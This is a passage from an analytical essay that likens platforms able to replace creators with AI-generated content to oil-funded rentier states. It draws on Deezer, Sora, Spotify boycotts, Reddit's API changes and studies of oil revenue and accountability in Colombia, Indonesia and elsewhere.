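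Until now, a listener who objected to AI music in general could only skip individual songs, if she recognised them as AI-generated. The switch would let Deezer count how many people use it and compare that with the 41 per cent who said they would like a filter. The interests people can express through their choices depend partly on which choices a platform offers. A service with only generated music would have no reason to offer the switch, because anyone who used it would have no music left to play.

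Deezer also has a commercial interest in the findings of the survey it commissioned, because it licenses its detection software to other companies and its labels set it apart from larger competitors. The Insider's *44% новых треков на стриминговом сервисе Deezer созданы искусственным интеллектом*, a report in Russian, describes the company as trying to turn detection and labelling into a marketing advantage. It also reports that Deezer made its first net profit in 2025 and gained direct subscribers, and that Lanternier credited the company's stance on AI with improving its reputation in the industry. This interest doesn't make the answers false, but respondents gave up nothing by agreeing that services should add a label.

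Deezer's commercial motive fits the critics' argument, since they expect a company to serve its listeners because it profits from doing so. But Deezer still needs musicians and record labels, who also want it to hold back generated tracks. Its conduct therefore shows what a platform does when creators and listeners want the same thing. A platform that no longer needed creators would face pressure only from listeners, and Deezer's case can't show how strong that pressure is by itself.

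### When a platform could do without its audience

A platform could also stop depending on its audience if somebody else paid. The most likely way is *cross-subsidy*, in which a company uses profits from one activity to pay for another.

Meta could easily afford this for Vibes. Its revenue was $56.3 billion in the first three months of 2026, of which $55 billion came from advertising on its apps (MarketBeat, *Meta Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). As of February, Vibes was free and Meta planned to test subscriptions for people who wanted to generate more videos (Kumari, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*, 2026). Meta was also testing a separate Vibes app, in Brazil and Mexico according to Social Media Today's *Meta’s Testing a Standalone AI Video App*. These reports don't establish what Vibes costs or which revenue covers it. But Meta loses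 almost no revenue when a user dislikes the feed, as long as she keeps using Instagram.

Meta told reporters that Vibes had strong early traction but gave no user numbers. It did report that people generated three times as much content in its AI app in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier. Social Media Today points out that this is a little misleading, because Vibes only launched in September and people had no simple way to make such videos before then. The owner of a subsidised service can choose how to measure its success, whereas a service funded by subscriptions has to persuade people to pay.

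OpenAI's Sora app shows why a subsidised platform should not be mistaken for an independent one. It launched at the end of September 2025 with a TikTok-style feed of generated videos, many showing users who had uploaded their own likeness. iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months* reports that downloads peaked at about 3.3 million in November and fell to roughly 1.1 million by February. Users spent an estimated 2.1 million dollars on extra video credits over the app's lifetime. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, and the product was no longer available from 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

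OpenAI gave no public reason at the time. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) repeats a report that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees the closure would free resources for the company's next models. It also attributes part of the decline in interest to OpenAI's limits on videos of celebrities. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of cuts to "side projects" that used a lot of server capacity, and its headline suggests Sora may return.

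The audience's waning interest may have contributed to the closure, which would support the critics' objection. But the people still using Sora had little bargaining power, because their payments were so small and OpenAI had other uses for the computers. In this respect a subsidised feed is more like a government that depends on foreign aid than one with its own oil. Brand's account of Jordan suggests that citizens put more pressure on their government when aid falls. Unlike Jordan's government, a company can close the service.

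Cross-subsidy therefore lets a service's managers ignore its audience, but only while the parent company has money to spare and a reason to spend it, such as testing a new model or keeping a rival out of the market. The parent usually still needs an audience somewhere. Meta's profits depend on people looking at Facebook and Instagram, so the company remains far from the empty cell in the table, whatever happens to Vibes.

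Bots could replace an audience more completely. An advertiser that pays each time a page or video loads may pay for loads by bots, so a site filled with generated work could earn money without creators or readers. A music fraud has already come close to this. Vice's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* (2026) reports that Michael Smith used bots to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and took more than 8 million dollars from streaming platforms. He has to pay back some of the money. It came from royalties, not advertising, but the scheme worked without musicians or listeners.

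The bot-streaming scheme still depended indirectly on human listeners, who were the ultimate source of the platforms' money. Platforms also have reason to look for such schemes. Deezer attributes most plays of fully AI-generated tracks to fraud and withholds royalties on the fraudulent plays it detects. Advertisers have a similar interest, because an advert played only to bots sells nothing. An oil state can sell its oil openly for decades, whereas a platform that relied on bots for its income would lose that income once its buyers found out what they were paying for.

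## The objection that people can leave a platform

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways of responding to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it, which he called *exit*, or stay and complain in the hope of improving it, which he called *voice*. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, he wrote that economists had been so attached to competition, which works through exit, that they disregarded voice, while political scientists had tended to disregard exit.

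The theory of the rentier state is mostly about voice, meaning citizens' ability to influence their government, because emigrating is hard. A citizen who emigrates may have to leave a job and relatives behind and live in another language. A music subscriber can cancel in a few minutes and hear most of the same songs on another service that evening. Critics of the analogy conclude that competition constrains platforms in a way it can't constrain states.

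People's ability to leave easily puts pressure on an organisation only if it loses something when they go. A streaming service that can replace its musicians with AI still loses money when a subscriber leaves, but very little when a musician does. AI therefore weakens a musician's threat to leave but not a listener's, even if both can leave as easily as before.

Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman's example was a failing public school. If the parents who care most move their children to private schools, the public school loses the people most likely to complain, and its officials may welcome the quiet. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a reassessment of his book half a century later, argues that leaders respond when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but are less responsive when leaving is moderately hard. If that is right, the objection depends on leaving being easy, because a platform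 that is moderately hard to leave could be less responsive than one nobody can leave.

### Musicians who left Spotify

In June 2025 Prima Materia, the investment company of Spotify's chief executive Daniel Ek, led a €600 million funding round for Helsing, a defence company that makes drones and AI software for weapons. That month the indie band Deerhoof announced it would take its music off Spotify. According to Michigan Public (2025), Xiu Xiu, King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard and Hotline TNT followed within weeks, and all the departing artists cited Ek's ties to Helsing. In September Massive Attack became the first act on a major label to join them, according to a later Michigan Public report (2025).

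EBU Spotlight's *Behind the Spotify boycott* points out that Spotify and Helsing are separate companies. The musicians removed their music from Spotify to protest against its chief executive Daniel Ek's investment in Helsing. They had little leverage because Spotify had nearly 700 million users and most of the departing bands had small followings by comparison. Spotify declined to comment on the departures. On 30 September, the same morning that the duo Sylvan Esso removed its music, Ek announced that he would step down as chief executive and become executive chairman. The timing alone doesn't show that the protest influenced his decision.

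Cirisano (2025), in *Some artists are leaving Spotify (again). Here’s what’s different now*, notes that several of these artists said they weren't earning much from Spotify anyway. They lost little by leaving, but Spotify probably lost little too, for the same reason. The acts whose departure would hurt Spotify most usually have more to lose, and they may not be able to decide alone. When Stereogum's *2025 in review* listed the departures, Massive Attack's music was still on the service, and Stereogum wondered what a major-label act has to go through to get out.

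King Gizzard stayed on Apple Music and Tidal, and let fans name their own price for its albums on Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners. Economists call using several services at once *multi-homing*. It makes leaving any one service easier for a band, because its fans can still find the music elsewhere. It also makes switching easier for listeners, who give up very little music. A musician who sold only through Spotify would have no outlet left after leaving it.

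AI could make even a popular band's departure less damaging to the service. Relix's *Bandcamp Bans AI-Generated Music* (2026) mentions an AI clone of King Gizzard among the generated uploads that had made headlines by January 2026. A band's style can still be imitated after it withdraws its recordings. Committed fans would presumably reject an imitation, but someone who likes fuzzy guitars while cooking might not notice the difference, and a service with enough such listeners can do without the band.

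### Why listeners and viewers may stay

Network effects and switching costs can keep an audience on a platform even when a better service exists. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, defines a *direct network effect* as one in which each user gains more from a product as more people adopt it, as with telephones. The effect is *indirect* when the gain comes through a related market, for instance when more viewers attract more video makers. A *switching cost* arises when a customer who has invested in one supplier would have to repeat that investment with another, such as a listener who has spent years building playlists.

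Suppose a video app is worth *q* + *a* × *n* to each user, where *q* is the quality of the app, *n* is the number of other people on it, and *a* is how much each of them adds. An established app has a quality of 4 and 100 other users who each add 0.05, so it is worth 4 + 5 = 9. A new app has a quality of 7 but no users. Anyone who moves to it alone gets 7 instead of 9, so nobody moves. If they all moved together, each would get 7 + 5 = 12.

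Once 21 of the 100 users have moved, everyone else does better by following. With 20 gone, the old app is worth 4 + 4 = 8 to a remaining user and the new one is worth 7 + 1 = 8, so one more departure makes the new app better. The established app's managers are safe as long as no group that large moves at about the same time. Klemperer notes that if customers could easily coordinate on the best offer, competition between networks would be unusually fierce, because each firm could win or lose everyone. In practice coordination is hard, and people tend to join whichever network they expect others to join.

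Some users who stay may even wish the service didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured how much American college students valued four weeks of TikTok. Its users would pay an average of $55 for their own access, and $39 if fewer people on campus were using it. Yet the same users would pay an average of $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on campus, including themselves. That average rose to $43 when the minority who didn't use TikTok were included.

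Students who used a platform they wanted gone most often explained that they feared missing out. In the video-app example, more users make the app more enjoyable, but on campus, more TikTok users also made life without TikTok worse. Students see one another every day, so the effect may be weaker among people whose friends live far apart. Still, these results make it hard to treat a large, stable audience as evidence that a platform gives people what they want.

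### What happened when users left Reddit and Twitter

In April 2023 Reddit, a discussion site whose users write and moderate most of its content, announced that it would charge outside developers for access to its data. Its chief executive's main reason was that AI companies had been training models on users' comments for free. The charges made the independent phone apps that many people used to read Reddit too expensive to run, including Apollo, whose developer claimed about 900,000 daily users. Volunteer moderators closed their forums in protest, and the site crashed at the protest's peak. Reddit went ahead and cut the apps off on 1 July.

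Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rehab*, followed 9,125 people who had posted in forums devoted to six of these apps. On an average day, 22 per cent fewer of them were active in August to November than in February to May, and they posted 16 per cent fewer comments. Among those who had publicly threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45 per cent.

Activity on Reddit as a whole barely changed. In the ten general forums that these app users visited most, the average number of people active each day went from about 127,200 to 126,700, well within normal fluctuation. The study counts only people who post or comment, so it can't detect the departure of people who only read. It also has no comparison group, and some of the 22 per cent might have left anyway. But 331 of them made their last comment on 30 June, compared with about six on an ordinary day, so the shutdown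 clearly caused many of them to leave.

The independent apps didn't show Reddit's adverts, so Reddit lost no advertising revenue when their users quit. It gained an average of about $12 a year from each user who switched to the official app. Waltenberger and colleagues estimate that closing the apps brought in an extra $16–18 million a year. Reddit also sold AI companies access to its data in deals worth more than $200 million over three years. Users who left had already written many of the comments covered by those deals.

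Some of the protesters went to Lemmy, a similar service that no single company runs. Its active users rose from 1,385 to about 69,000 between June and July 2023, then fell to around 32,000 over the following months. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, some users moved to Mastodon, another service without a central owner. In the research that Waltenberger and colleagues review, these users often kept using both services and eventually went back to Twitter. A study of academics attributed this to the lack of a suitable alternative. These findings are about Mastodon, so they don't rule out more success with later rivals such as Bluesky and Threads.

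In terms of the video-app example, the early leavers never reached the 20 they needed, even though thousands had announced their intentions in public and they knew roughly who agreed with them. This gives little support to the claim that competition keeps a platform responsive when people use it because of the other people there.

### If the platform makes its own videos

A platform that uses AI to replace its creators could make it easier for its audience to leave, because it could weaken the network effect that protected Reddit and Twitter. Suppose people use the established video app mainly because other users make the videos, and the app then starts generating its own. Each additional user now adds less value, so *a* might fall from 0.05 to 0.01. The established app is then worth 4 + 1 = 5, and anyone can get 7 by moving to the new one, even if nobody else does.

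This calculation leaves out the value of the generated videos. Suppose they are worth 4, which fully replaces the value users have stopped getting from one another. The established app's own quality rises to 8 and its total value stays at 9, so a newcomer worth 7 attracts nobody. If the newcomer can generate videos just as good, it is worth 7 + 4 = 11, and people will again leave one at a time. Whether creator independence makes exit easier depends on whether rivals can get comparable generators.

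*a* may also fall less than this suggests, because creators are only one reason to care who else uses an app. Students who fear missing out want to know what their friends are watching, and a generated video would give them just as much to talk about the next day. The prediction that leaving gets easier fits a sleep playlist better than a feed that people watch to keep up with one another.

Music also differs from social media in that most major services carry the same recordings, so listeners lose little by switching. But a generated track may exist on only one service. A listener who has grown fond of that track, or of a generator that has learned to produce exactly the piano music she likes, would lose it by switching. Replacing musicians would then make it harder to leave.

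### What could hold people in place instead

The media analyst Doug Shapiro argues that when a product becomes very cheap to make, profits move to the scarce things people use with it. His *What If All Media is Marketing?* gives the example of Apple, which reportedly loses a billion dollars a year on its video service and presumably benefits in other ways, such as by tying customers more firmly to its devices. For a platform without creators, the scarce things might be its records of what each user likes, the computers that run its generators, or its ability to vouch for who made a song.

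Personal data work as a switching cost. Suppose the established app is worth 5 and the new one 7, as above, but the old one has adapted so well to a user's tastes that she would lose 4 by starting again. Moving alone then gives her 3. Even if everyone moved together, each would get only 7 + 1 − 4 = 4, which is still less than 5. Enough people can overcome a network effect by coordinating, but that doesn't remove a large switching cost.

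The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, addresses both obstacles. These platforms must let users transfer the data they have provided or generated by using the service, free of charge and continuously if they wish. This *data portability* would reduce the 4. The Act also requires large messaging services such as WhatsApp to let rival services exchange messages with them on request. This *interoperability* deals with network effects, because *n* would then include people on both services. In the original example, the new app would be worth 12 to the first person who moved.

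As adopted in 2022, however, the Act requires this interoperability only for messaging, not for social-media feeds. The EU hasn't designated Spotify under the Act, so Spotify's European users have to rely on a narrower portability right in general data-protection law. Even a complete viewing history might help a rival only a little, since a recommendation system also learns from millions of other people. A video maker who takes her own data with her still can't transfer her followers, who have to move themselves.

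Klemperer recommends that policymakers cautiously favor compatibility and look most closely at markets where firms have chosen to be incompatible. That advice would apply to a platform if its generated works, or the preferences it learns from them, can't be used elsewhere.

Computing power would matter most for video. Stratechery's *Content and Community* argues that AI has already made content a commodity, because a chatbot can write up any idea on request. If the same becomes true of video, a small rival could rent a good generator, and owning computers would give the established app little protection. But OpenAI reportedly closed Sora partly to make resources available for its next models, which suggests that a free feed of generated video is expensive even for a large company. Songs take much less computing to generate, so this barrier would probably be lower for new music services.

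### Who can vouch for a human musician

Artists could depend on platforms to prove their authenticity even as platforms need them less. Poleg's *Artificial Monopolies* discusses "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Universal Music had it taken off YouTube and other large services and urged them to find and remove similar fakes. Poleg concluded that listeners who want to be sure they are hearing Drake will have to use a service that vouches for him. On this argument, artists can no longer prove on their own that they are real, so leaving the big platforms becomes harder.

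Bandcamp shows that a smaller service can offer the same assurance. In January 2026 it banned music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI and any use of AI to impersonate other artists or styles, according to Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform* (2026). The company said it wanted fans to be confident that humans had made the music they found there, in an announcement quoted in The Needle Drop's *Bandcamp bans AI music from the platform*. CMS's *AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that Bandcamp's general manager, Dan Melnick, called it an "artist first platform".

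The critics would predict a ban like Bandcamp's, because if larger services carry generated music, some listeners and musicians will want a service that doesn't, and a competitor can make money by providing it. But the phrase "in substantial part" is an obvious weak point in the ban, since musicians use AI for anything from cleaning up a recording to composing the whole song. Bandcamp's assurance depends on its ability to tell these uses apart, and Deezer has found partial use of AI harder to detect than full use.

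Bandcamp's ban on generated music may put little pressure on Spotify. A fan can buy an album on Bandcamp and keep her Spotify subscription for the car. Spotify still gets her money, so it has no reason to reconsider what it recommends. The ban helps musicians more directly, because Bandcamp has to rely on them for its music, but how much it helps depends on how many people buy there.

### When every service offers the same substitute

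Being able to leave a platform helps people only if they have a better one to join. Hirschman described a market in which every firm's product has the same fault, so unhappy customers leave one firm for another while that firm's unhappy customers do the reverse. If three music services each lose 5 per cent of their subscribers every month and win the same number from the other two, none of them shrinks. This can happen without the firms conspiring. Hirschman thought such competition could even suit them, because customers who are busy looking for a better product don't join together to demand one.

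Cheap generated music could produce this outcome. Suppose it saves each service 3 dollars per subscriber a month, and competition lowers prices by the same amount. Nine listeners in ten prefer human musicians, but not enough to pay 3 dollars more a month for them, while the tenth would pay it. A rival can serve listeners like the tenth if there are enough of them to cover its costs. The other nine may also want musicians to be able to make a living, but each would still choose the generated music at those prices, so no threat to leave would bring the musicians back.

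People could still cancel every music service, but that limits how bad the services can become only at the point where they are no longer worth their price. Long before then, the listeners who care most about human musicians would probably have left for somewhere like Bandcamp. As with the parents in Hirschman's example, their departure would mean fewer complaints to the large services, and managers could easily mistake this for satisfaction.

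## The objection that the finding about states is weak or conditional

Critics who raise the two objections above accept that oil money makes governments less accountable but deny that platforms are in the same position. Other critics doubt the finding about governments itself. Researchers can't assign oil to countries in an experiment, so they have had to infer its effects from countries that differ in many other ways. They have disagreed about the results for more than twenty years.

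### Countries with oil and countries without

Ross collected data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, including a yearly score for how democratic each government was and the value of the state's oil and mineral exports relative to its economy. He used regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another while holding other measured differences constant. He tested whether big exporters had lower democracy scores than states with similar incomes, Muslim shares of the population and past scores.

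The pattern held outside the Middle East too, and for other minerals as well as oil, but not for other kinds of commodity. The last result fits Beblawi's requirement that only a few people generate the rent, since a coffee harvest needs far more workers than an oil field.

Ross had weaker evidence for his three mechanisms, partly because fewer countries had data on matters such as industrial jobs. In the smaller samples he used to test whether oil holds back skilled work, neither oil nor minerals was significantly related to democracy, and he wrote that this made it hard to be confident about the results. Oil exporters had fewer men working in industry, as the modernization effect predicts, but more women. Ross described what he found as "at least limited support", which is fair.

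A comparison between countries also can't rule out that oil happens to lie under places that would have been authoritarian anyway. Ross quotes Dick Cheney's joking complaint that God hadn't seen fit to put oil and gas where there were democratic governments. That coincidence would also explain Ross's results. Ross gives another example of how such patterns can mislead. Until the mid-1970s Catholic countries tended to be less democratic than others, which could have suggested that Catholicism prevents democracy, but Spain, Portugal and most of Latin America democratized soon afterwards.

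Researchers can reduce this problem with *fixed effects*, which give every country its own baseline, so that the estimate draws only on changes within each country. This compares Norway in one year with Norway in another, which removes the effect of lasting differences in culture or geography. Ross reports in a footnote that when he used fixed effects, oil was no longer significant, and only income and a country's earlier democracy score were.

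That footnote is less damaging than it looks. Most large exporters already had their oil in 1971, so his data contain few countries that went from having none to having a lot. A method that uses only changes within countries will therefore find little. But the footnote does mean that his main result rests on differences between countries, whereas the theory is about how oil changes a country.

### The same countries before and after oil

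Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, went back much further to see such changes. They collected government revenue figures for Mexico and Venezuela from 1821, for Norway from 1814, and for several other producers from independence or earlier. They then checked whether a country became less democratic as its government relied more on oil or minerals. They found no effect in either direction, and reached the same conclusion about oil and authoritarianism in the version they published in 2011.

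Haber and Menaldo object that the earlier work treats Venezuela as a country that would have developed like Denmark if it hadn't found oil. They think Colombia is a better comparison. The two countries were one until 1830, and both were poor, racially stratified and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. Colombia had almost no oil revenue for most of the century. Yet both got rid of military rulers within about a year of each other, in 1957 and 1958, and replaced them with elected governments.

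A dictatorship that stays a dictatorship is harder to interpret, because oil might have prevented it from changing. Haber and Menaldo therefore compare each producer with neighbours in its region that don't depend on resources. If the neighbours became more democratic and the producer didn't, oil may be the reason. This works reasonably well in Latin America. It is more doubtful in the Middle East, because oil money spreads beyond the countries that produce oil. Jordan exports no oil, but it has relied partly on foreign aid and on money sent home by workers abroad. If oil money also helps keep the neighbours' governments in power, the comparison will hide oil's effect on the producer.

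The study of individual countries also leaves out Kuwait, which was a major producer before it became independent, so it has no period of independence before oil to compare. Haber and Menaldo defend the omission as a matter of logic, and nobody can observe an independent Kuwait without oil. But Beblawi developed his theory largely from the Gulf, and this method can't test it in Kuwait, one of its best cases. Haber and Menaldo's second test, on countries around the world from 1961 to 2000, uses fixed effects and agrees with the first, but it covers a shorter period and so has some of the weakness of Ross's data.

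Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014, in *The Big Oil Change*, that the effect of oil had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies ran the oil industry in most producing countries and kept much of the rent. Governments then nationalised the industry or took a far larger share. Andersen and Ross reanalysed the Haber and Menaldo data, allowing oil's effect to differ after this change, and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy in the later period. An average over two centuries could hide this, because rulers didn't receive most of the oil money for most of that time.

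Their reply fits the theory well, although a critic can object that they chose the dividing line after seeing how the debate had gone. But they had an independent reason to choose it, since the nationalisations are documented and a ruler can't use money that goes to shareholders in London. Ross's 2015 review of the literature concluded that oil tends to make authoritarian governments last longer, which is a narrower claim than that oil is bad for democracy everywhere. Oil could have this effect without ever turning a democracy into a dictatorship.

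Who collects the rent also matters for platforms. Suppose the illustrative platform could earn 90 from generated tracks without its creators, but another company owns the music generator and charges 50 for it. The platform's fallback is then only 40, so creators get 30 instead of 5. Most of the gain from replacing musicians would go to the generator's owner, much as foreign companies once took most of the gain from Iranian oil. If the platform builds its own generator at little cost, its fallback rises to 90. Replacing creators therefore makes a platform independent only if it keeps the savings.

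### Two kinds of money in Colombian towns

Towns in the same country share a constitution, a currency and a legal system, so comparing them avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared what 969 Colombian municipalities did with extra money from local property taxes and from oil between 2005 and 2011.

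Property owners in Colombia pay tax on an official valuation of their land and buildings. A national agency is supposed to revise the valuations every five years, but the average town had waited more than eleven years for its urban properties. A revision raises a town's property tax revenue by about a quarter. A town with an energetic mayor might both collect more tax and run better schools, so Martínez needed increases that the mayor hadn't brought about. The agency largely decides when to revise a town's valuations, mostly according to how old they are. He checked thirty other characteristics of the towns, such as crime and the results of local elections, and only one was related to the timing, though one or two would probably appear related by chance.

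For oil, he used the world price. Companies pay a fixed share of the value of the oil they extract as royalties, and much of that money goes to the towns where they extract it. Colombia accounts for less than 1 per cent of world oil exports, so a Colombian mayor can't affect the price. When the price rose, towns that already produced oil got more money, with larger increases for those that had produced more in the past.

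Martínez measured the services that the law meant royalties to improve, so the comparison should have favored royalties over property tax. Towns had to spend at least three-quarters of their royalties on education, health, drinking water and sanitation until they met certain targets, which most hadn't met, but they could spend most of their property tax on whatever they liked.

He found that an extra 10,000 pesos per inhabitant in property tax, about half of what the average town collected, raised school enrolment by 1.4 per cent and improved an index of water quality by 14 per cent. The same amount in royalties had almost no effect on either. Tax revenue also paid for more schools, but neither source of revenue reduced infant mortality.

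Martínez reports that tax revenue had at least ten times the effect of royalties. This ratio is sensitive to small errors in the estimated effect of royalties. If royalties improved a service by a tenth of a per cent and taxes by one per cent, the ratio would be ten, but a small error in the first number could make it five or a hundred. It is safer to conclude that taxes helped and royalties had no detectable benefit. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, *Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance*, Martínez claims only that tax revenue had a larger effect, so the tenfold figure is best treated as a result of the 2016 draft.

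Both versions also examine whether local officials faced disciplinary action. In 2016 Martínez assembled 1,381 disciplinary cases from a national watchdog's announcements. An extra 10,000 pesos of royalties per inhabitant raised the probability that the mayor would be prosecuted during a term by 1 percentage point, from an average of 19 per cent, and the probability of removal from office by half a point, from 8 per cent. The mayor of Yopal, in an oil-rich area, provided spa treatments for city hall workers. Officials in Arauca gave about 5 million dollars of royalties to an informal firm, which went bankrupt.

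Some of this could reflect the amount of money involved, since a richer town has more to steal and may attract more attention from investigators. The published version partly answers this by reporting that extra tax revenue made the prosecution of a mayor less likely, while royalties made it more likely, particularly for misconduct in public spending. If only the amount mattered, both kinds of money should have had the same effect on prosecutions.

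The evidence is less clear on what residents did about it. In the 2016 draft, each extra 10,000 pesos of property tax revenue seemed to make protests about public services 1 percentage point more common, compared with an average of 2.8 per cent. Royalties seemed to make them slightly rarer, but neither estimate was precise, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Colombian mayors also couldn't stand for re-election, so they can't have improved the schools simply to win another term. Martínez's evidence that the source of the money mattered is stronger than his evidence that pressure from taxpayers was the reason.

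Violence may be another part of the explanation. In *Do Natural Resources Influence Who Comes to Power, and How?*, Dube and Carreri found that when the world oil price rose, politicians linked to right-wing paramilitary groups won office more often in Colombia's oil-producing towns, and elections became less competitive. The effect was larger in areas with more conflict. Martínez found that royalties did almost no good even in towns where a different armed group, the FARC guerrillas, had been inactive, but that doesn't rule out the influence of the paramilitaries. If paramilitaries chose some of the mayors, part of the damage from oil had a cause that is absent from disputes over playlists.

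Researchers disagree even about the first step in the rentier argument, that royalties lead towns to tax less. In 2012 Colombia changed its royalty rules, cutting royalties for some towns and raising them for others. Castaneda and two co-authors reported in 2025 that towns that lost royalties then taxed more, and those that gained royalties taxed less. But Ome, Giles Álvarez and colleagues (2026) found in *The effectiveness of natural resources funds* that resource windfalls had no effect on Colombian towns' tax revenue.

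Evidence from other countries is mixed too. Martínez cites work by Lucie Gadenne on Brazil, where towns that joined a programme to improve tax collection also improved their school buildings, while towns that received larger transfers did not. But towns chose whether to join, and well-run ones may have been keener to do so. In Norway, Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues found that extra income of any kind made local governments less efficient, but that income from hydroelectric power did so less than other revenue, which is the opposite of what the rentier theory would predict.

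### Do people who pay demand more?

Laura Paler tested the citizens' side of the theory directly, by giving people different experiences of where public money comes from. *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler 2012) describes an experiment with 1,863 randomly chosen residents of 93 villages in Blora, a district of Central Java, Indonesia. The district has oil and depends heavily on money from the central government. Paler ran the experiment as part of a public awareness campaign in the months before the June 2010 election for district head.

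Some participants, chosen at random, paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard what share of its revenue came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard what share came from windfalls. Paler tried to inform both groups equally well about the budget, so that any difference between them would come from how they felt about the money. She then asked in a survey how willing they were to monitor the government and whether they supported the incumbent. She also invited them to join a postcard campaign. Sending a card took a little effort, so it is better evidence of commitment than telling an interviewer that one cares about corruption.

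The people who paid the tax were more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent. In the dissertation, Paler found little sign that they were more willing to take part in politics in general. The published article, *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), reports an increase in monitoring and in political action against the incumbent. Both accounts support the theory, but the effect was on particular kinds of political behaviour after a simulated payment in one district.

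FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of attempts to check published research, lists one reproduction of the study and classes it as failed. That label is misleading, because the reproduction used Paler's own data and code and got the same result, or close enough, for seven of the eight claims it checked. The eighth didn't reproduce even approximately. This is mildly reassuring about her calculations, but it can't show whether villagers elsewhere would behave the same way, because nobody repeated the experiment.

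Lucy Martin's laboratory experiments in Uganda, published in 2014, also support the theory. Martínez summarises her result and Paler's as showing that people are more willing to give something up to punish a misbehaving government when it spends their taxes than when it spends other income, even if they know just as much about that income. Martin attributes this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain.

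Suppose a woman earns 10 coins and pays 4 in tax. An official should return all 4 as public services but returns only 2, so she ends up with 8 coins' worth and feels that she has lost 2. Another woman earns 6 coins and pays no tax. The official receives 4 coins from a donor, keeps 2 and gives her the other 2 as services. She also ends up with 8, but feels that she has gained 2 because she started with 6. The official keeps 2 coins in both cases, but if people punish officials because of their losses, the first woman is more likely to punish the official.

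Later experiments in Ghana and Uganda were less favourable. Brandon de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found little sign that people were more willing to act over misused taxes than over misused oil money or foreign aid. The results may differ from Indonesia's because of how the experiments were designed, or because people in each place think about oil differently. Ghanaians who believe the country's oil belongs to its citizens may resent its theft as much as taxpayers resent the theft of their taxes.

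### Owning the money or knowing about it

These studies leave two explanations for why taxes might make a government more accountable. Taxpayers may feel that the money is theirs, or they may know more about how much there is.

The second explanation is that residents know less about royalty revenue than about tax revenue, and it doesn't require any feeling of ownership. Suppose a mayor has 100 million pesos for a school and builds one worth 60 million. Residents who know the budget can see that 40 million is missing. If the money came from royalties, and they know only that the budget was between 60 and 140 million, the mayor might be honest and have had only 60 million to spend. Martínez gives a version of this argument as a mathematical model. He points out that people in an oil town know it receives oil money, but would have to follow prices and production to know whether it received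 more this year, whereas they get a property tax bill at home.

The explanations imply different remedies. If people lack information, publishing each town's royalties in a form they can understand should make mayors behave better. But if people lack a sense of ownership, they might read the figures and not care.

Paler's results give some support to both. Since she tried to keep information equal, the taxed group's greater vigilance suggests that paying affected motivation. She attributed this to a stronger feeling that the budget belonged to them, which came from thinking that taxes made up a larger share of the district's revenue. But she also gave randomly chosen people in both groups new information about the district's spending. People in the windfall group who received it cared as much about misuse as those who had paid the tax.

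In the dissertation, windfalls made people less inclined to look for information about the government, but no more tolerant of waste once somebody showed it to them. The two explanations may therefore describe successive steps. If this is right, a reporter or an auditor can have some of the same effect as taxation by giving people information they wouldn't have looked for. Martínez says that his Colombian data can't distinguish between the explanations.

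Like a taxpayer, a subscriber to a music service sees what she pays, because the charge appears on her bank statement every month. But like the resident of an oil town, she doesn't see where the money goes, including what share musicians receive or how many tracks on her sleep playlist a stock-music company supplied at a lower rate. Pelly's reporting on Spotify gave listeners this information. Paler's results suggest that some listeners would care about it if it reached them, though she studied villagers and a district government, and a listener may not think a company's budget concerns her.

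### Norway, Botswana and Kuwait

Many scholars now think the effect of oil depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives. Norway, the usual example, had a constitution in 1814 and governments that answered to parliament from 1884, long before companies made the first big oil discovery in its waters in 1969. By then it also had a competent civil service and voters who were used to removing governments, and oil made the state rich without making it less democratic.

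Norway was already a prosperous country, so we can learn little from it about poor ones. Botswana was among the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966. Prospectors found a major diamond deposit the following year, and diamonds later supplied much of the government's revenue. Botswana has held regular multiparty elections since independence. Admirers of its institutions often point to the traditional public assemblies where chiefs heard complaints long before the diamonds were found. But the same party won every national election until 2024, when it lost and handed over power. Until then, an observer could have concluded either that diamonds had not harmed Botswana's democracy or that they had helped a popular party stay in office.

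Kuwait fits less neatly. As Crystal found, its merchants lost their earlier influence once the government had oil money. Yet in 1962, when Kuwait was already rich from oil, it adopted a constitution that gave it an elected parliament. For decades that parliament questioned ministers and blocked government plans, far more than its counterparts elsewhere in the Gulf. Oil evidently didn't prevent a fairly assertive parliament from emerging, but the parliament couldn't stop the emir from suspending it in 2024.

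The merchants and Norway's voters may have fared differently because their influence came from different sources. The merchants had a say because the ruler needed their money, so they lost their say when he found another source of money. Norwegians had a constitutional right to vote that didn't depend on how much tax they paid. On this reading, institutions protect people from a windfall if those institutions no longer depend on the need that the windfall removes. Three countries are too few to establish this, and they also differ in other ways.

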